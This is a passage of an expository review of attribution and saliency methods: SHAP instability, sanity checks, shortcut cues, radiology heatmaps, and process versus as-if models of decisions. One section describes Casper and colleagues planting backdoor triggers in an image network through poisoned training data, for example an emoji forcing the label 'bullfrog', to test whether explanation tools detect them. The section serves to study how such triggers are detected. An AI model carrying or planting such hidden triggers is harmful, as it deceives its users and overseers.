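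When features are correlated, retraining a model can also change which one ranks first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show this in *The Attribution Impossibility*, although they misdescribe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist (SHAP has both properties). In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data with different random starting points, and SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Each ranking may be accurate for the model it came from, so the instability limits what a ranking implies about the data or the next version of the model. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models makes reversals rare, but the averaged scores don't describe the single model that refused an applicant.

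The impossibility theorem also doesn't apply to methods that lack one of the two properties. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for scoring the internal parts of language models and includes a proof that the method is neither complete nor linear. Only the differences between its scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this method, but that is no evidence that the method works, because the theorem wouldn't apply to random scores either.

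### Running the model again

The simplest way to find out what a model does near an example is to run it on nearby inputs. No complete attribution method can distinguish the ramp from the high peak, but their outputs at t = 0.9 and t = 1.1 differ. The ramp outputs 0.9 and 1.1, while the high peak outputs 1.2 and 0.8.

Two runs could still miss a narrow spike between them, so Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test with many. To find out whether a feature matters within a window, the analyst runs the model at n random values of that feature and reports an effect if any output differs. If the feature has no effect, the outputs never differ, so the specificity is 1. If it does have an effect, and there is a limit to how steep the model can be, the output must differ over a stretch of some minimum width. Each run then has at least some probability p of landing there, and the sensitivity is at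 least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which approaches 1 as n grows. If p is one in a thousand, about 2,300 runs give a sensitivity of 90%.

The test needs more runs as the stretch gets narrower. If p is one in ten thousand, the same sensitivity takes about 23,000 runs. At the speed that Ribeiro and colleagues measured for a model of 1,000 decision trees, that would take less than 14 seconds, which is easily practical for a bank. For a large language model with thousands of words of input, testing every word this way would take a great deal of computation. The analyst also has to know or assume a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Changing one entry while holding the rest fixed can again produce applicants who could not exist.

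An applicant cannot run the bank's model, so the bank would have to run it and include the result in the letter. Günther and colleagues show that the wording then matters. If the bank states only that a utilisation of 40% would have led to approval, the applicant can conclude nothing about 39% unless the model is known to be simple. If the bank can guarantee that no smaller change to the application would have reversed the decision, the applicant learns that every application in between would also have been refused. The programs used in practice to find such changes search by rules of thumb, so they cannot give that guarantee.

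## What saliency maps have shown in image recognition

Attribution methods are better suited to photographs than to loan applications, although the impossibility theorem covers both. Besides the single pass from input to output, images have the advantage that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so even when individual scores are noisy, together they can form a patch in roughly the right place. A person can recognise what is in the patch, cut it out or paste it into another photograph, and run the network again. The most convincing results with saliency maps combine a map with this kind of intervention.

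### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Researchers call a model that relies on one a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioner's subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the person's face.

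The best-documented shortcut in image recognition is a classifier's use of source tags to recognise horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a classifier based on an older technique, Fisher vectors. Both were trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses accurately. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's maps were strongest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming the source of the picture, and nobody had noticed that these tags went with horses.

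Two tests confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs significantly lowered its score for "horse" and left the network's score virtually unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These tests are better evidence than the map, and anyone who already suspected the tag could have run them without one. The map was useful because it suggested what to test. The tests show that the classifier's behaviour depends on the tag, but not what it computes from the tag.

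The other famous case is weaker as a discovery. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but they had picked the training photographs so that the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They knew the answer beforehand, and the cue shown in the map was large and familiar.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps from a whole dataset for a person to inspect. Changing the style of padding then strongly affected the network's output.

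### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

An edge detector can outline a bird without using a model, and the result can look much the same as a convincing saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether maps change when the model does. If a map stays the same whatever the model has learned, nobody can use it to infer what that particular model would do.

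"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) describes two tests. In the first, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each layer. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared the maps from this network, which could only guess on new images, with those from a network trained on the true labels.

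Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method discards negative values during the backward pass and produces crisper pictures. Its maps did not change however many layers were random, and for the network with shuffled labels they still marked most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Once the top layers were random, the correlation between the old and new scores dropped to zero because positive and negative scores had changed places. But the shape of the bird was still visible after several more blocks of layers were randomised, so a user looking only at the map's brightness might not have noticed that anything was wrong. A rerun, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to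 randomisation.

Later critics accepted that a map should depend on the model but disputed the verdict on guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that when a picture shows a single digit, even an untrained network's map could reasonably highlight the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. The trained and untrained networks' maps would then be similar because both are right. To avoid this, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked just the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for an untrained one. Plain gradients did the same, so the redesigned test gave no reason to prefer either method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed check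 applies to a combination of method, network and task, and does not prove that the method ignores the weights in general.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using the test to rank methods. Maps of pure noise get excellent scores because they have nothing in common with each other. Gradients in common types of network resemble noise, which helps gradient-based maps pass. Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

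Binder and colleagues also replaced high-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, though it had done worse than both in the randomisation test.

The critics are right that these tests are a poor way to rank saliency methods. Failing a test counts against a method only if the correct map should have changed, and passing is weak evidence for a method because noise also passes. But their arguments don't refute the warning about visual inspection, since a map can trace an object neatly even when the network has learned nothing about it.

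### Heatmaps and radiologists

According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, doctors could use heatmaps to see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, measured how closely heatmaps match the areas radiologists mark. The team took networks that recognise ten conditions on chest X-rays and applied seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined each condition to provide the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined it again to show how well people agree.

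The researchers scored the maps by overlap and by hits. Overlap is the area that the map and the reference outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. A hit means that the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average it did worse than the second group of radiologists. In the preprint, the gap was 26.6% for overlap and 29.4% for hits, but the results varied a lot between conditions. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Maps were worst for small areas with complicated shapes. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley quotes the team as saying that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate" individual clinical decisions.

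A badly placed map is harder to interpret as evidence about the model. The networks detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the map's highest-scoring pixel lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The networks may have used something else that tends to appear with such devices, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong part of the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can hardly distinguish between these explanations.

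This problem affects every test that compares a map with a human outline. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that if a classifier exploits the background, even a faithful map will get a poor localisation score, so it measures localisation and faithfulness separately. One solution is to build images in which the background cannot help the classifier. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The scenes do not predict the shape, so a network that names the shape correctly is presumably using the shape itself, and any saliency the map assigns to the background is a mistake. The drawback is that the test images are nothing like an X-ray.

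Some medical results are more favourable. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists and found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as they matched one another's. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

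The gain in accuracy may be partly due to practice, because the radiologists always saw the maps on the second reading. The gain also measures how well they diagnosed cancer, not how well they understood the model. A map that marks the tumour helps a doctor even if the model based its answer on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose highlights improved people's results without being faithful to how the system decided.

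### Cues that the user does not suspect

A developer who already suspects a hospital tag can test for it directly. Maps would be more valuable if they also revealed cues that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting cues in training images. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, to grade knee arthritis and to recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, one class always came with a cue, either a tag, stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes made it predict the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and sound if the rate was below 10% for every cue.

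When the images contained the tag, the maps of faulty networks marked it fairly well, but the maps of sound networks often marked it too. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Two random images score close to 0, and identical images score 1.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
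|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of sound networks were closer to the ideal than those of faulty ones. A bright tag on one of these maps was little evidence that the network relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

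A developer who does not know about the tag may have only images without it, and maps of those images cannot mark the tag. The researchers compared faulty and sound networks on such images and concluded that the maps did not reveal the fault. This conclusion is open to question, because the maps did differ. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers themselves class as weak. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this idea and argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues, because those of faulty and sound models can be told apart. However, a developer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and a difference between two maps does not identify the cue.

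The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With no explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious cues. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group with a median of 2 had received both a warning and explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user names.

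### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested saliency methods on a task that should have been easy. They planted triggers in an image network by altering a small part of its training data. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network label the photograph "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The four triggers they used to test saliency methods were small pictures pasted into photographs, so they knew exactly which pixels caused the wrong label.

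They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs containing the triggers, for two types of network, and measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's true position. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which they used for comparison. Gradient saliency, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest, including Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, did not.

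This is strong evidence against using these methods to find bugs, because the conditions favoured them. The images already contained the trigger, and a developer looking for an unknown bug could not count on having such images. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers as unusually strong associations, so real bugs may be harder to find. However, correlation over individual pixels is a strict measure, and a blurry map centred on the emoji could be useful to a person despite a modest score. Occlusion's success may not extend to other bugs, because it has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and features that act together.

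Casper and colleagues also planted triggers that change the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of elephant skin. They left these out of the saliency test, and it is hard to see what a correct heatmap would show when the trigger is everywhere. Instead they tried methods that generate new images to provoke the wrong answer, without needing any image that contains the trigger. People looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No single method helped them choose correctly more than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none worked for the style triggers.

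A trigger that stands out can also make a method look better than it is. *Feature salience* (2026) finds that explanations highlight what is conspicuous in an image more than what is informative for the task. It warns that artificial lesions pasted into medical images may therefore inflate benchmark scores, and calls for new benchmarks with cues that blend into the background. It also suggests rechecking earlier successes, including those with video games, where important objects often contrast sharply with a plain background.

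### Predicting what the model will do

If a map helps someone understand a model, they should be able to predict the model's answers to new images better than someone who has not seen the map. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. The same attribution method helped much more in some scenarios than in others, so a good result in one is weak evidence that the method will help in another. *Sparks of Explainability*, the 2025 work on human users, suggests a reason for such differences, which is that maps cannot help when the important regions of different classes look alike.

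Even when saliency maps help, a simpler aid may work as well. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, attribution maps were no more effective than showing users the most similar training images. This matters to developers who have limited time to investigate a suspicious model.

### What a map is good for

The newest evaluations no longer rely on a single score to judge a map. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares fifteen methods on nine measures and sets three requirements. A map should mark the pixels that the classifier relies on, fall on the object, and change when the analyst asks about a different class. The maps in Rudin's example, which looked the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", would fail the third requirement even if they fell on the dog.

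Results also depend on the task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested heatmaps on networks that distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. It swapped image regions for the same regions of a matching source image, because blanking them out creates an off-distribution input. The paper reports a negative result but limits it to AI-image detection, because several methods beat a random map at explaining object recognition in earlier comparisons. Object recognition is easier to explain with a heatmap because the evidence usually sits in one place and has a name, while the traces of an image generator may be neither localized nor nameable.

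Maps are a reasonable first check for a suspected cue that is large and visible, such as a hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise computing them on images that contain the cue, and for the class associated with it. Maps can also highlight the tag for networks that don't rely on it, so the developer then has to remove it from some images and add it to others, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses. A blurred background has to be tested in the same way, but the map won't help the developer think of it.

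Maps can still reveal a cue that nobody suspected, as the horse tag shows. That tag was easier to find because it appeared in the images under inspection, had a clear outline, and did not show up on the maps of a second classifier with similar accuracy. Clinicians who reviewed 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, saw signs that it was responding to image artefacts in 9 of them, although it had classified all 100 images correctly. The developers can test each of those 9 cases by masking the suspected artefact. The other 91 heatmaps do not rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut could be missing from those images or have no shape that a clinician would recognise.

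## Why the same behaviour can come from different decision processes

Removing the source tag from a horse photograph and rerunning the classifier is an experiment on the classifier. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP automate many such experiments by changing the input and recording how the output changes. A common description of saliency methods overlooks this. For example, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write that explanation methods are "only correlation-based (input-output)" and do not make causal inferences.

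For many methods this is wrong, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why. The inputs of a program are causes of its output, whatever causes what in the world outside the computer. An applicant's real income is one thing and the income figure that the bank enters into its model is another, and anyone who can run the model can change the figure while leaving the other entries alone. In the notation of causal inference, the expected output after setting the features in S to the values x_S is

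E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where the remaining features X_rest vary as they do in the data, without adjusting to match x_S. SHAP's usual version fills in missing features in this way. Lundberg and Lee treated it as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right quantity to compute.

One version of SHAP can give half the credit to a column that the model never reads, because that column always matches one the model does read. The criticism that SHAP only reflects correlation applies to this version, but not to the one that Janzing and colleagues defend, which gives the unread column a score of 0.

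Changing a single entry in a credit application shows how that entry affects the program's output. In practice, paying off a credit card may change several entries at once, so its overall effect on the output may be different. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes scores that include such indirect effects, but computing them requires causal knowledge about applicants that the model does not contain.

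Attribution methods can measure the causes of a model's output, but only those in its input. A complete account of these causes would specify the function f, which gives the model's output for every possible input. It would not identify the sequence of computations the model uses to produce f.

### Three ways for two models to agree

Suppose the bank receives each applicant's utilisation from two credit bureaus, and the two figures have always matched. One model reads only the first figure and another reads only the second. They agree on every past applicant, so no analysis of past outputs can tell them apart, but a single run in which the figures differ can. Which figure a model reads matters as soon as one bureau makes a mistake, because only the model that reads that bureau's figure will then refuse the wrong person.

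When columns are correlated, the analyst at least knows where to look. Two models may also agree on every tested input but differ on others, perhaps for applicants with no credit history. Further tests will reveal the difference only if they include inputs on which the models disagree. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that comparing outputs one by one can establish whether two programs always agree when the set of inputs is finite, but no general procedure can do so for arbitrary programs with infinitely many inputs. Even a finite set may be far too large to check. An application form with ten entries and 100 possible values for each allows 10²⁰ applications, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about three million years.

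Two models may give the same output for every possible input and differ only in how they compute it. No input can distinguish them, and neither can gradients, which depend only on the function. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT can give such networks different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fault because the scores may then reflect unimportant details of the model. Those details may matter to someone asking about the process, but the scores do not describe them. Evidence about the process has to come from recording or altering the models' activations and weights.

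### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that are almost a pure example of this last kind of agreement. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture that shows everything the network does. The two networks produce effectively identical pictures of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues gave the other the same architecture and random weights, then trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull.

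Every internal unit also has a value at each pixel, so the researchers could display each unit as a picture. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were a patchwork with no symmetry until the output layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every such change distorted the picture meaninglessly.

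This difference has no effect on any output as long as nobody alters either network, so someone who only wants a picture of a skull can ignore it. It matters when a developer trains a network further, edits it or removes parts of it, because the same change can have very different results in the two networks. It also matters to anyone who wants to use an internal value as a warning signal, since one network may have a unit for the relevant property and the other may not.

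Kumar and colleagues argue that a disorganised internal structure may also harm generalisation, meaning performance on new inputs. Two networks that agree on all inputs must generalise equally well, so the argument applies only to models whose agreement people have checked on a sample, which includes every large language model. In their example, GPT-3, an early language model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They infer that it used different procedures for the two sums, which is plausible, but ordinary testing was enough to find the fault.

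### What counts as the same process

Two processes are easier to tell apart when each unit can be displayed as a picture. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around after 59, much as hours wrap around after 12, and concluded that the networks had learned two different algorithms. Both place the numbers on a circle. The "Clock" algorithm adds the two angles, just as a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The "Pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds the slice of the circle that contains it.

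The Pizza algorithm can be recognised by a weakness. Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet, so the score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the numbers are. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in one network but not the other. After they isolated single circles inside the first network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

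If the output is just the final answer, these networks differ only internally. If it includes the scores for all 59 possible answers, they compute different functions, and someone could tell them apart without looking inside. An analyst who claims that two models behave identically therefore has to specify what counts as output.

The evidence for two algorithms has also come into question. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, but studied whole groups of units together. In both networks, the first-layer values formed nearly the same flat disc, which is the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. They conclude that both networks implement the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in practice. Both teams could read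 every weight, so access to the interior was not enough to settle the question. (Even in a single network, analysts may find several circuits, or subsets of components, that each seem to carry out the behaviour.)

Whether two systems use the same algorithm depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) uses the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent only if they also follow the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider the strong standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers and propose a looser one, based on features of the activity such as trial and revision. Equal outputs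 alone establish only weak equivalence and do not meet either of the other two standards.

### Hoffman's clinical judges

Psychologists ran into this problem long before neural networks were common. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wanted to describe how clinicians combine test results, symptoms and personal history into a judgement. He fitted a weighted sum to each judge's decisions:

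J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + A_kX_k

Here J is the judgement, the Xs are the pieces of information, and the As are the weights that best reproduce the judge's decisions. Two of his judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information each. The weighted sums correlated .948 with the first judge's decisions and .829 with the second's. Both judges gave somewhat different estimates when they repeated the task some days later, and this inconsistency limits how well any formula can predict their decisions. Correcting for it raised the correlations to 1.00 and .907, which means the weighted sum predicted practically everything that was predictable in the first judge's decisions.

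Hoffman nevertheless warned that even perfect prediction would not mean that anyone had discovered the mental process. His example was a judge whose decisions fit two formulas equally well:

J = X + Y

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the formulas give the same result whenever X + Y is not negative. If X and Y are scores that are never negative, it is impossible to tell from the decisions which formula was used. If X + Y can be −3, one such case is enough to tell the formulas apart, because the second gives 3 instead.

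Paul Hoffman borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to describe a formula that may capture a judge's decisions while the underlying process remains unknown. Calcite and aragonite similarly share a chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but have different crystal structures.

In Hoffman's view, a predictive model offers "a level of description and explanation which suffices for scientific purposes", and it need not resemble anything inside the person. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict a clinician's next judgement on a similar patient. It fits less well with the questions Hoffman hoped to study, such as whether training could teach a judge who adds up scores to use more complex patterns. Two judges described by the same equation might respond quite differently to the same training.

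Hoffman also asked the judges how they decided. Each distributed 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance, and he compared the points with weights derived from the fitted formula. He published the comparison as graphs and did not report a correlation. The second judge's account agreed closely with the formula. The first judge's account differed noticeably on three of the nine pieces of information, even though that judge's decisions were easier to predict.

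In another of Hoffman's examples, a psychologist claimed to judge people's sociability from patterns in eight personality scores, with some scores mattering only in pairs and only when they were extreme. Hoffman presents a model built from this description. Its predictions correlated .88 with the psychologist's judgements, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated .91. He suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are. But by his own argument, the higher correlation does not show that the psychologist was adding up scores, because a process that uses patterns can produce judgements very close to a weighted sum.

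Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made a similar comparison with two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat, each with randomly chosen weights for five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training examples. The researchers fitted weights to the models' new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and fitted weights correlated .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75. The correlations were only .10 and −.01 for models that had not learned the characters' preferences, so common sense does not explain the result.

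Plunkett and colleagues describe these as reports of internal processes. But like Hoffman, they judged the reports' accuracy against a formula fitted to choices, and his warning applies to their formula too. The experiment shows that the models can describe how their choices depend on the attributes, but not that they compute a weighted sum or can report the steps they do follow.

### Process data and the priority heuristic

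Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data*, distinguish "as-if" models, which only relate inputs to decisions, from process models, which also describe the mental steps in between. They accept that decisions are the right test for an as-if model, but argue that data about the mental steps should count as much as decisions when testing a process model. Researchers collect such data by recording eye movements, asking people to think aloud, or tracking which information they look up. According to the survey *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (2017), decision research has moved from simple algebraic theories towards the mental processes behind choices.

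The dispute over the priority heuristic is a good example of what these data add. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed this rule in 2006 to describe how people choose between two gambles. As *Beyond the Surface* presents it, the rule has up to three steps:

1. Compare the worst payoffs. If they differ by more than 10% of the highest payoff, choose the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst payoffs. If they differ by more than 0.1, choose the gamble with the lower one.
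3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher best payoff.

Suppose gamble A pays €100 or €30 with equal probability, and gamble B pays €80 or €10, also with equal probability. The worst payoffs differ by €20, which is more than 10% of €100, so the heuristic selects A at the first step. Someone who multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results gets averages of €65 and €45 and also selects A, so an observer cannot tell from the choice which method the person used.

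Two people can choose the same gamble through different decision processes, and what each person looks at might show which process they used. To calculate a weighted average, people need each payoff together with its probability, whereas the priority heuristic can settle some choices from the payoffs alone. Software such as MouselabWeb hides every number until the participant opens its cell, and records the order in which cells are opened and the time spent on each. In *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (2008), Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen found that the heuristic accounted for some of the variation in attention to payoffs, but not for people's frequent moves between a payoff and its probability.

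The heuristic's inventors accepted this kind of test. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013), they derived numerical predictions of how often people would look up each piece of information and in which direction they would search, then tested these predictions in two experiments. By then both sides agreed that fitting people's choices was not enough to show how they decided.

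Look-up data can rule out some decision processes without identifying the right one, because a person can look at a probability and then ignore it. The data can still show that a theory that predicts choices well is wrong about the process. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues cite work by Glöckner and Herbold, which found that prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, was a good as-if model but that its assumptions about the process had to be rejected.

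Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, is a recent example of this problem. Richardson and colleagues report that it predicts people's behaviour in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use the instructions' meaning. Changing the input was enough to reveal this difference between Centaur and people, which its accurate predictions had not shown.

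### Taxi policies that behave identically

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, went further than most researchers in establishing that their models behaved alike. They used a simulated taxi that has to pick up passengers and take them to their destinations before its fuel runs out. They trained 100 neural networks, each with a different random starting point, to imitate the best action for every state of the simulation, as calculated by software. A program then checked each network's behaviour in every state it could reach, including every place where passengers might randomly appear. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and were certain to complete five jobs.

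The researchers then ranked ten input features by gradient saliency, averaged over all the states in the training data. Fuel ranked second and the taxi's horizontal position third for some policies, and the order was reversed for others. Gross and colleagues conclude that the policies behave identically but differ in internal structure, so the same outcomes have different but equally valid explanations.

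The rankings do not fully support this conclusion. The checking program covered only the states that each policy can reach, but the gradients came from the whole dataset, which includes states the taxi never visits. The policies may choose different actions in those states, which would affect the rankings.

Gradients could differ even in the states the taxi visits. Each network scores every action and the policy takes the action with the highest score, so two policies can both drive north with different scores. The features are also whole numbers, while a gradient measures the effect of a tiny fractional change that never occurs in the simulation. For example, t and t² are equal at 0 and at 1, but their slopes at 1 are 1 and 2.

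In all the rankings that Gross and colleagues print, the top feature is "done", which presumably marks whether the run has ended. If so, "done" has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make, and its high rank reflects states in which the choice of action no longer matters.

If two networks gave the same scores for every input, including fractional ones, their gradients would be identical. The different rankings therefore show that the 82 policies are different functions that agree in every state the taxi reaches. Their weights must also differ, but the rankings do not show which steps of the computation differ, or whether the policies reach any of their actual decisions in different ways. The rankings also do not contradict each other, since each may be correct for its own policy.

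Gross and colleagues also gave five of the identical policies a longer task. The table shows the probability that each one completed all its jobs:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

None of the five policies could complete nine jobs. Gross and colleagues interpret this as revealing internal differences, but any functions that agree on the tested states and differ elsewhere would be expected to behave this way. The failures are the paper's most useful result for someone choosing a taxi policy, and they were found by changing the environment, as other researchers have done with agents that play Atari games. The paper leaves to future work how differences in the rankings relate to particular changes in the environment, so it is unknown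 whether anyone could have predicted from the rankings that the third policy would fail half the time with one extra job.

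## Time series and business process records

When a bank's model forecasts a customer's March balance, January's balance may influence the forecast directly, because the model uses that figure, or only indirectly, through February's balance. A heatmap with one score per month doesn't distinguish between the two.

A customer who wonders whether spending less in January would have changed the forecast needs to know the total effect, both direct and indirect, while a developer who wants to know which figures the model uses needs only the direct effect.

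### Three forecasting models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues from three small models that the usual methods confuse these influences. Each model forecasts the third value of a series from the first two, x₁ and x₂:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

For f₁ and f₂, the data follow x₂ = δx₁ + ε, where ε is random noise. Of the two, only f₂ uses x₁, so the correct score for x₁ is 0 under f₁ and above 0 under f₂. For f₃ there is no noise, so x₂ always equals δx₁. The bracketed term is therefore always 0, and f₃ makes the same forecast as f₁ on all real data.

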